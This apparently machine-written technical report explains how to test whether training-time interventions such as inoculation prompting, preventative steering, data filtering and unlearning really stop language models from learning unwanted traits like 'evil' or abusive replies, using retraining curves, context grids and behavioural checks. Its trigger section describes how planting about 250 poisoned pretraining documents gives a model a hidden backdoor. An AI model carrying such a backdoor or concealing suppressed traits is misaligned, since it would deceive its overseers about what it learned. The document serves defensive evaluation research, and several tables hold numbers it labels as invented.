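Inoculation behaved as expected, but steering raised the loss. The evil vector lowered the loss only up to a strength of about 1, and the loss was lowest at 0.75. Protection kept improving well beyond that, as the evil score fell from 63.3 at strength 1 to 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9.

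The chain rule links the two measurements. If ε is the strength of steering and h_t is the activation at token t, then

dL/dε = Σ_t (∂L/∂h_t) · v

Here L is the total loss. At the vector strength that minimizes L, the right-hand side is zero, so training has no overall push along v. At higher strengths, the vector makes the activations more evil than the training replies warrant, so gradient descent trains the parameters to counteract it. That correction remains when the trainer removes the vector.

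To test whether this push matters, the researchers controlled it directly. Without any vector or prompt, they forced the gradient's component along v to point away from evil at every layer. After one epoch on evil data, the score was 0.5 instead of 90.0. Under steering, removing the component weakened the protection, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2. Under inoculation, removing it made no difference. So the push explains part of how steering works, but inoculation must work in some other way.

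The two methods also differ when the model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues trained a model until it scored 91.7 for evil, then continued training it on the same data. Compared with continued training without a defence, steering lowered the final score by 61.0 points, while inoculation with three prompts lowered it by only 0.7. So if a company's starting model is already somewhat abusive, a high adversarial loss after steering may mean that steering removed old behaviour as well as preventing new learning.

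Neither inoculation nor steering was better on both models. On Llama-3.1-8B, with settings matched as closely as possible, inoculation brought the evil score down to 0.9 and steering brought it down to 55.8. On a larger Qwen model, the score was 64.1 with inoculation and 62.5 with steering.

### Training tokens and epochs

The choice of which tokens count towards the training loss can affect how much of the wanted trait survives inoculation. The trainer can average the loss over every token, including the system prompt and the user's question, or over the reply tokens alone. Grant and colleagues used all tokens in their main experiments. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Tan and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, counts only the reply tokens.

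To see whether this mattered, Grant and colleagues repeated the Spanish and capitals experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. They compared how much the model learned to capitalise with and without the inoculation prompt "You always speak in Spanish."

| Source of the Spanish replies | Training recipe | Capitalisation retained |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from English answers | Loss on all tokens | 35% |
| Translated from English answers | Loss on reply tokens only | 92% |
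| Translated from English answers | Full recipe of Tan and colleagues | 98% |
| Written in Spanish by the model | Loss on all tokens | 3% |
| Written in Spanish by the model | Full recipe of Tan and colleagues | 58% |

Inoculation suppressed Spanish almost completely in every row. With translated replies, the method went from blocking most of the wanted trait to keeping nearly all of it when the only change was which tokens counted. Tan and colleagues' full recipe also used a higher learning rate, fewer trainable parameters and one epoch instead of three.

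Whether the loss covered all tokens or only the replies mattered less with the malicious replies, which the model had written itself. Grant and colleagues put these replies in capitals and used one fixed "evil" prompt that never mentioned capitals. The model retained 2% of the capitalisation with the loss on all tokens and 3% with the loss on replies alone. Similarly, a single prompt about capitals left only 18% of the evil score, while neutral prompts left at least 92% of it at every stage of training. Other traits therefore seem to become tied to a fixed prompt mainly when the prompt already describes part of the data.

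They couldn't reproduce the other half of the Spanish experiment, in which Tan and colleagues found that a model kept speaking Spanish despite a prompt about capitals. Even with the same recipe and the same kind of model, the prompt also suppressed most of the Spanish, cutting its score from 99.3 to 21.5.

Longer training made inoculation look more selective but less protective. The comparison used three "evil" prompts and the loss on all tokens, and measured the percentage of each trait retained relative to an undefended model at the same epoch.

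| Trait | After epoch 1 | After epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 9% | 35% |
| Capitals | 9% | 51% |

After one epoch, the model showed little of either trait without the prompt. Two epochs later, it had recovered about half of the capitalisation and a third of the evil. Grant and colleagues took both measurements from one three-epoch run with a single seed, so the measurements don't show exactly what a planned one-epoch run would give. But they are a good reason to test the effect of context at several checkpoints instead of only at the end.

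### A grid of contexts

The company can check for conditional learning by measuring both held-out losses in four contexts: no added line, the training line, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated line. Any added line goes where the training line was during training, and only the transcript tokens count towards the loss.

The company also needs a model trained on the same mixture with an irrelevant line, such as "Our main office is in Leeds." If the company uses the same line for the unrelated test context, the column for that context also shows how this model performs in its own training context.

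Here is an invented grid. Each cell gives the abusive loss followed by the polite loss.

| Model | No added line | "You are an agent who insults customers" | "Be rude to the people you serve" | "Our main office is in Leeds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.40 / 2.52 | 2.38 / 2.54 | 2.38 / 2.54 | 2.41 / 2.52 |
| Intervened | 3.00 / 2.70 | 2.40 / 2.53 | 2.55 / 2.58 | 2.97 / 2.69 |
| Irrelevant-line model | 2.96 / 2.68 | 2.82 / 2.69 | 2.82 / 2.69 | 2.45 / 2.53 |
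| Clean-only reference | 3.20 / 2.50 | 3.00 / 2.52 | 3.00 / 2.52 | 3.21 / 2.50 |

The reference model needs testing in every context because a request for insults makes any model more likely to produce abuse, even one that never trained on it. Here the request lowers the reference model's loss on abusive text from 3.20 to 3.00, so a drop of 0.20 in the intervened model would not show that it had learned anything about abuse.

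Calculating the share of learning prevented separately for each column accounts for this. With the training line, for example, the share is (2.40 − 2.38) / (3.00 − 2.38) = 0.02/0.62, or 0.03.

| Model | No added line | Training line | Paraphrase | Unrelated line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervened | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Irrelevant-line model | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

The intervention appeared to prevent three quarters of the learning, but this effect almost disappeared when the company restored the training line. The model had learned about as much as the control, with most of that learning tied to the line. A paraphrase of the line also brought out much of the learning, so keeping the exact wording secret would not help much.

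The wording of the request hardly mattered. The irrelevant-line model, trained with a sentence about an office in Leeds, had a share of 0.70 without any added line, close to the 0.75 for the model trained with the request for insults. This effect also disappeared when the sentence was restored.

The losses on polite transcripts follow the same pattern. The intervened model's loss is 0.01 nats below the control's with the line and 0.18 nats above it without the line. The model therefore learned to predict polite transcripts about as well as the control, but only in its training context. The loss without the line, taken alone, would look like general damage.

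If the inoculation were selective, the irrelevant-line model would match the control at about 2.40 without any added line, while the intervened model would stay near 3.00 and keep a polite loss near 2.52. The intervened model's share might still drop with the request for insults, since an inoculated model can learn the trait and show it only when asked. If the intervened model had learned almost nothing about abuse, its share would stay high in all four columns.

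For preventative steering, the company would test with the vector, without it, with a similar vector made from different questions, and with a random vector of the same length. The extra model would train with a random vector. Each test should also include at least two ordinary system prompts, because Grant and colleagues' steered model showed most of its remaining evil only with the system prompt from training.

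Another context to test is one with no system prompt. Riché and Warncke point out that a model can tie a trait to the formatting markers around system prompts, which stay the same even when the prompts vary throughout training.

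## Checking the result by retraining and by behaviour

Even if the company's grid had come out well, with the intervened model's share near 0.75 in every context, the model could have learned more about abuse than those prompts brought out. To look for hidden learning, the company can train the finished model briefly on some abusive transcripts and measure how fast its loss falls on others. A model usually needs much less training to regain access to something it already learned than to learn it for the first time.

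### The retraining curve

The number of retraining steps is hard to interpret without a baseline, because recovery in 100 steps might be fast for one kind of text and slow for another. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* identifies the lack of a baseline as the main problem with tests that count steps. The clean-only reference provides that baseline because it was not trained on the abusive transcripts and has to learn from them for the first time.

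The test has four steps:

1. Divide the held-out abusive transcripts into a retraining set and a test set, keeping each template and call centre on one side.
2. Retrain the control, the intervened model and the reference on the same retraining examples, in the same order and with the same settings.
3. Measure the loss on the abusive test set and on polite transcripts before retraining and every few steps during it.
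4. Compare the intervened model's curve with the reference's, starting from the point where the two have the same loss.

Here are invented losses on the abusive test set for two interventions that both start at 3.00.

| Retraining steps | Clean-only reference | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.62 |
| 50 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 2.60 | 2.58 | 2.42 |
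| 200 | 2.47 | 2.46 | 2.40 |

The reference's loss takes 10 steps to fall from 3.20 to 3.00. From 3.00, Intervention A follows the reference's curve about 10 steps ahead, so its model had learned a little about abuse and is learning the rest from scratch. Intervention B's loss falls from 3.00 to 2.62 in 10 steps. The reference needs more than 80 steps for the same drop, so Intervention B's model had learned much more than its original loss suggested.

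The control needs retraining too, because extra abusive transcripts will probably improve it. If its loss falls from 2.40 to 2.37 in 200 steps, 2.37 is the right standard for full recovery at that point.

General damage to the model can distort the retraining curve in either direction. A damaged model may learn everything slowly, which looks like missing knowledge, or its loss on abusive text may fall quickly because retraining repairs its grammar, which looks like hidden knowledge. The losses on polite text help to detect both problems. The company can also repeat the test from checkpoints of the reference and control models that match the intervened model's clean loss.

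Another check is to retrain on clean text alone, since polite transcripts can't teach a model to predict insults. If this retraining lowers the intervened model's loss on abusive text much more than the reference's, and general repair doesn't explain the difference, the intervention had only suppressed what the model had learned. O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar test by fine-tuning their models on Wikipedia text. Their filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve. The protection quickly wore off in an unfiltered model they had treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations when they relate to a chosen subject.

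Fast recovery is stronger evidence than slow recovery. A model that recovers much faster than the reference almost certainly already had some of the knowledge, but a model that recovers slowly may just resist this particular form of retraining. Some methods, including TAR, are designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, so they could slow recovery without removing any knowledge.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

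Retraining on abusive transcripts teaches the model about abuse, so a falling loss can reflect both what the model already knew and what it has just learned. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger separated the two by retraining the model on one set of facts, T, and testing it on another set, V, that can't be worked out from T. If accuracy on V rises, the model must already have had the information.

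They define removal with an example. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a developer had trained a model on that date and then removed the fact. If removal is complete, nobody should be able to tell from the parameters which of the two dates the model originally learned. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained model's parameters, U is the removal method and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that one can't guess from general knowledge. Any model that knows roughly what the organization does could rule out the Middle Ages.

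The researchers worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used three collections of facts from its pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the MMLU exam, and questions from the WMDP hazard exam with overlapping questions removed. They divided each collection into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. For MMLU, each part covered a separate group of subjects. They tried to remove the facts using plain statements, but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a method that suppressed only one wording would not pass.

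They tested three removal methods. One raised the loss on the unwanted facts while lowering it on other text, one was RMU, and one trained the model on wrong answers. All had to keep at least 95% of the original accuracy on other material. The researchers then computed

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the treated model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

The original model is also retrained, because practice with multiple-choice questions could raise its score without adding any facts. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. These results cover methods from 2024 and don't show how later methods, or methods that act during training, would perform.

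A recovery rate of 0 isn't a realistic target, because random answers to four-option questions give 25% accuracy. If the original model scores 60%, a treated model that answers at random has a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 52.8%, which is 79% of the way from random guessing to the original score.

The fourth collection was a set of invented people and their years of birth, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that methods look more robust when they remove recently taught facts than when they remove knowledge from pretraining. A developer who wants to protect a pretrained model should therefore not rely on a trial with recently taught facts.

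The same design works for interventions during training, except that the facts in V must have been in the adversarial training data, unlike in the tests on held-out transcripts. Otherwise the intervened model has nothing to recover. The company could put 500 invented customer complaints in its abusive transcripts, each with a random reference number, then retrain on 400 of the numbers (T) and test the other 100 (V). To check that the facts are independent, it can also retrain the clean-only reference on T. If that model's accuracy on V rises, the two sets share information or the retraining has taught the format of the questions.

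### Equal retraining budgets

A comparison of retrained models is fair only if each model gets the same amount and variety of data. This can be hard to arrange, as the virology experiment of Cloud and colleagues shows. After the deletion, they used 32 steps of training on general web text to repair the model, and 20 steps on two documents about hazardous biology to try to reteach it virology. At its lowest, the loss on other such documents was 0.182 nats above its original value, compared with 0.032 for general text. The biology figure was still 0.171 when they left out the 20 vocabulary items, such as "virus" and "vaccine", that they had used to steer the learning.

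In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that retraining had not given the model an equal chance to recover on the two kinds of text. The general text was 32 different examples, but the biology text was two examples repeated ten times. A model can memorise two documents within a few steps and learn little about any others, so its performance on biology might have recovered less even if the method had removed nothing.

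The researchers replied that they had meant the general text only to make the model coherent again, and that it had lowered both losses. But they accepted the criticism and retrained the model on its ordinary training mixture, which included some of the hazardous biology. They repeated this retraining 12 times with different data. The general loss returned almost to its value before the deletion, while the biology loss stayed about 0.1 nats above its earlier value. In this fairer test, the effect was a little over half its original size. Without a model trained on filtered data, we can't tell how close this increase brings the biology loss to that of a model that never learned virology.

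Cloud and colleagues did have such a model in a smaller experiment. They trained 28-million-parameter models on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, and tried to keep the models from learning about those stories. Then they retrained each model on 64 forest stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other forest stories. When all the forest stories had labels, RMU produced the highest loss before retraining, but retraining undid most of its effect, and the filtered model had the highest loss afterwards. After a correction for general damage, gradient routing was only about as robust as RMU. When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing did better than filtering both before and after retraining.

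In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of trials of each removal method with different settings. Every trial had the same computing budget for removal and the same budget for relearning. In the tests that used loss, they rejected any trial that raised loss on ordinary text by more than 0.05 nats. Their baseline was a model that went through relearning without any removal. In their preliminary experiments, almost every method produced a high loss on the unwanted text, but relearning typically reversed this at once.

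The search picks the settings that best survive one form of relearning, so a method tuned this way may do much worse against a different learning rate or set of documents. The final test should therefore use a retraining recipe that was not used to develop the method. Sondej and colleagues suggest following up with prompts designed to bring out the removed behaviour and with Deeb and Roger's independent-facts test.

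Giving every model the same learning rate isn't always fair either. If an intervention makes the gradients on abusive text unusually small, the model will barely change at a low learning rate but might recover quickly at a higher one. Deeb and Roger tried several rates and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on V. The company could try the same five rates on each model and compare the models' fastest recoveries. It would use one part of the test set to choose the rate and another to measure the result.

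### How long filtered and masked models resist

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues retrained every parameter of each model on equal amounts of biology and other text. They counted the steps each model took to bring its biology loss down to that of the control model trained on unfiltered data.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Control treated with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
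| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU had clearly left most of the biology in place. The masked model took as long as the strictly filtered one, as one would expect if it had to learn biology from scratch. The difference between 325 and 350 steps means little, especially since every figure is a multiple of 25 and the researchers may have measured the loss only every 25 steps. The control had about 137 million tokens of biology articles in its original training data, and the filtered models needed a lot of retraining, with roughly two thirds as much biology text.

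The masked model started with a higher biology loss than either filtered model and was slightly weaker in general, and these differences could have slowed its recovery. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test from matched checkpoints of the filtered models. The masked model again took about as many steps as the weakly filtered one to reach the control's loss. Its biology loss was higher than the strictly filtered model's for only about the first 100 steps.

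During retraining, the masked model's biology loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, but then the two curves merged and masking no longer had an advantage over the weak filter. The researchers take the faster initial drop as a sign that masking had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially. The first few updates may instead have corrected very low probabilities left by the deletion, which could happen even if the model had no hidden biology knowledge.

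O'Brien and colleagues retrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models for much longer, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. Some runs changed every parameter, while others trained only a small add-on. They tested the models on the WMDP-Bio exam. The filtered models resisted this retraining better than the models protected by circuit breaking, and the researchers estimate a more than tenfold improvement over existing methods.

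The retraining text came from the document collection that accompanies the exam, so it could teach the models new answers as well as uncover hidden ones. This makes the filtered models' low scores more convincing, but any rise in a score could be new learning. The independent-facts design would distinguish new learning from the recovery of hidden knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a strong barrier in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and exams cost over $200,000 to make.

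The 2026 retraining tests of RMU by Rathi and Radford and by Glarou and Jaggi fit the same pattern.

These experiments all concern knowledge, but the company is trying to prevent a tendency to be abusive. Its chat model learned plenty of insults in pretraining, so even the clean-only reference may become abusive after a few steps of retraining. In that case the retraining test has little power, because a model would become abusive quickly whether or not the intervention had worked. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in only a few documents, but not for toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests.

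### When loss and ability disagree

Shilov and colleagues describe loss as a proxy for capability. Their models were too small to produce meaningful scores on exams such as WMDP, so their experiments can't show whether a model with a high biology loss would fail at a real biology task.

A tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability when a task needs many correct steps. Suppose a laboratory procedure has 20 critical details and a single mistake ruins it. The control gets each detail right with probability 0.95, and the intervened model with probability 0.80.

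| | Control | Intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each critical detail | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Loss on critical details | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Probability of getting all 20 right | 36% | 1.2% |

If one token in 20 is a critical detail and the models are equally good at the rest, their average losses differ by less than 0.01 nats. A held-out loss test would show almost no prevention, even though the intervened model can almost never complete the procedure.

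The opposite error is also possible. An intervention may make a model avoid the vocabulary and style of biology papers without removing its knowledge of the facts. Its loss on papers then rises sharply, but it still answers questions correctly in plain language. A model can also use knowledge from its prompt that it lacks in its parameters. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could answer questions about a biology paper when its abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

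### Multiple-choice shortcuts

Exams measure ability more directly than loss does, but a model can often do well on multiple-choice questions without having learned the subject. For example, the correct option might be the longest because the question writer added qualifications to make it accurate. Suppose choosing the longest option correctly answers 30% of the questions on a four-option biology exam. A model that has learned no biology, but uses this shortcut where it works and guesses on the rest, would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 47.5%. An evaluator who expected 25% would wrongly conclude that filtering had failed.

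The company could give a model the options without the questions and discard any items the model answers correctly more often than chance. It could also use a cloze test, which asks the question without listing the options and compares the probabilities the model gives to each full answer. This prevents the model from comparing the options, although the wording of an answer can still affect its probability.

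O'Brien and colleagues tested the defences on a multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio designed to limit shortcuts and on a cloze version. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores more than filtering did, but filtering lowered cloze scores more, bringing them down to chance level.

A similar disagreement appeared when the researchers changed the models' internal activations to raise their scores. They searched for changes that made each model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to other questions. The changes were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions. The researchers suggest that the models had learned general tricks for choosing among options. If so, testing only with multiple-choice questions would have made it look as if the changes had recovered hidden biology knowledge.

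The clean-only reference also helps here because it can use most of the same shortcuts. If it scores 45% on the exam and the intervened model scores 46%, the result is no evidence that the intervened model learned more.

### Triggers and small amounts of contamination

Some kinds of learning show up only under a condition that ordinary test text doesn't contain. Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), planted documents in pretraining data so that a trigger would make the model write degraded text. They appended the trigger to 300 prompts and counted the attack as successful if the perplexity of the text increased by more than 50. High perplexity was therefore evidence that the model had learned the unwanted behaviour, whereas in tests of prevented learning it is usually evidence that the model hasn't.

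Comparing a model's perplexity with and without the trigger also cancels much of the effect of general damage. An evaluator testing an intervention against such an attack should still run the same comparison on the clean-only reference model, because a strange string may slightly raise any model's perplexity. If the intervention worked, the trigger should raise the intervened model's perplexity no more than it raises the reference's.

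In these experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their proportion. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model trains on 260 billion tokens. If each poisoned document had 1,000 tokens, all 250 together would make up about one token in a million.

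A filter that catches 99% of 25,000 poisoned documents still lets 250 through. A simple backdoor probably takes fewer examples to learn than a scientific subject, so 250 isn't a general threshold for harmful data. But an error rate that did no harm in a small model may not be safe in a large one, because the same rate would let through many more documents from its larger training set.

In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) asks whether learning from a small amount of bad data is visible inside a model before it affects the model's answers. He fine-tuned small models on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful. For each test prompt, he subtracted the original model's activations at one layer from the fine-tuned model's. He then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features, to remove features associated with writing style. The score was the size of the remaining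 difference.

On a half-billion-parameter model, these scores perfectly separated contaminated from clean training, even at 1% contamination. Fine-tuning on a harmless change of persona did not set off the detector. The detector was less reliable on one of the three other models, where its AUC was about 0.82 at 5% contamination. It was also less reliable when training changed only a small add-on to the network.

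Parekh also looked for harmful answers in generated text, after exaggerating the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions to make rare behaviour more common. He reports a detectable signal at 7.5% contamination and above but none at 5% or below. (The paper's abstract gives the threshold as above 7.5%, but its results include a detection at 7.5%.)

The claim that outputs show no sign of contamination at lower rates is weaker than it seems. It rests on only 30 prompts, and 30 harmless answers would be consistent with a true harmful-answer rate of almost 10%. In another experiment in the same paper, a model with 5% contamination gave harmful answers 70% of the time before Parekh suppressed some of its features. That is hard to reconcile with outputs showing no sign of contamination at 5%, unless the two experiments used very different prompts.

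Generated text also measures a model's output less precisely than the probabilities it is sampled from. Suppose contamination raises the probability that a model begins an abusive reply from 0.0001 to 0.01. The loss on that opening falls by 4.6 nats, yet 30 sampled replies would contain no abuse about 74% of the time. Parekh found that comparing the two models' output probabilities worked as well as the activation score on a separate task, telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (AUC 0.96 for both). The company should therefore measure the loss on abusive replies before it concludes that only activations can reveal the contamination.

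Activation scores can still be useful as a warning. If the intervened model's activations on abusive transcripts have shifted much more than the reference's, the company has a reason to retrain the model and look harder for hidden learning. The shift alone doesn't show what the model learned or whether it would ever affect the model's behaviour.

### Which behavioural checks to add

The company should collect replies from its control, intervened and reference models to several hundred new customer messages, including angry ones. People who don't know which model wrote each reply should then count the abusive ones. A set as small as Parekh's 30 prompts could easily miss rare abuse. Collecting several replies to each message helps reveal rare behaviour, but it doesn't make up for a narrow choice of messages.

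Some of the test prompts should be designed to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved exam questions before each new one. In another test, they used an automated search to find a string of characters that raised scores on 32 practice questions. Such tests take much less compute than retraining. If they raise the intervened model's score well above the reference's, the company has evidence of hidden learning without needing to retrain.

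To test whether a model can use knowledge of a subject such as biology, the evaluator should include tasks that require combining several facts, and score both the separate steps and the finished answer. The models should attempt each task with and without relevant documents. A model that succeeds only with the documents may lack the facts but still have the skill to use them, which matters if it will have access to a search engine. As with the losses, the control must be able to do the task. Otherwise, a low score from the intervened model is not evidence that the intervention prevented learning.

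**Unplanned side effects.** A fixed list of tests can't cover changes that nobody expected. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, let a language model search for them:

1. Group a large collection of prompts by subject, and have both versions of the model answer each prompt.
2. Show another language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group and ask it to describe how the two versions differ.
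3. Give this description to a separate judging model, which uses it to guess which version wrote each of a new set of answers.
4. Keep the description only if the guesses are better than chance after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

The researchers gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, and in every run at least one description identified the persona. They also tried the method on a Llama model after someone had edited ten facts directly in its parameters. Tests based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change, but in free-form answers the edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. At least one of the edits involved the capital of Albania, so the edits had probably affected more than the facts they targeted.

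They also tested a model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions based on questions about personality and values passed the test, but about 10 of 50 did when the prompts asked the model to continue a text about a person or other subject. The treated model more often left blanks, gave generic answers or got facts wrong. The effect was small (the best description had an AUC of 0.644), but an evaluator who used only the personality questions would have missed it.

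Each description cost about $0.09 to generate and test, so the company could afford thousands. It should compare the intervened model with the control rather than with the starting model, because differences from the starting model would mostly be things the transcripts were supposed to teach. Comparing the intervened model with the reference as well would show how it still differs from a model that never saw the abuse.

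Pope and colleagues warn that the search covers typical answers and can miss rare failures. A description that helps the judge tell the models apart may also combine several differences, only some of which are real. The company should split any worrying description into separate claims and test each one on new prompts.
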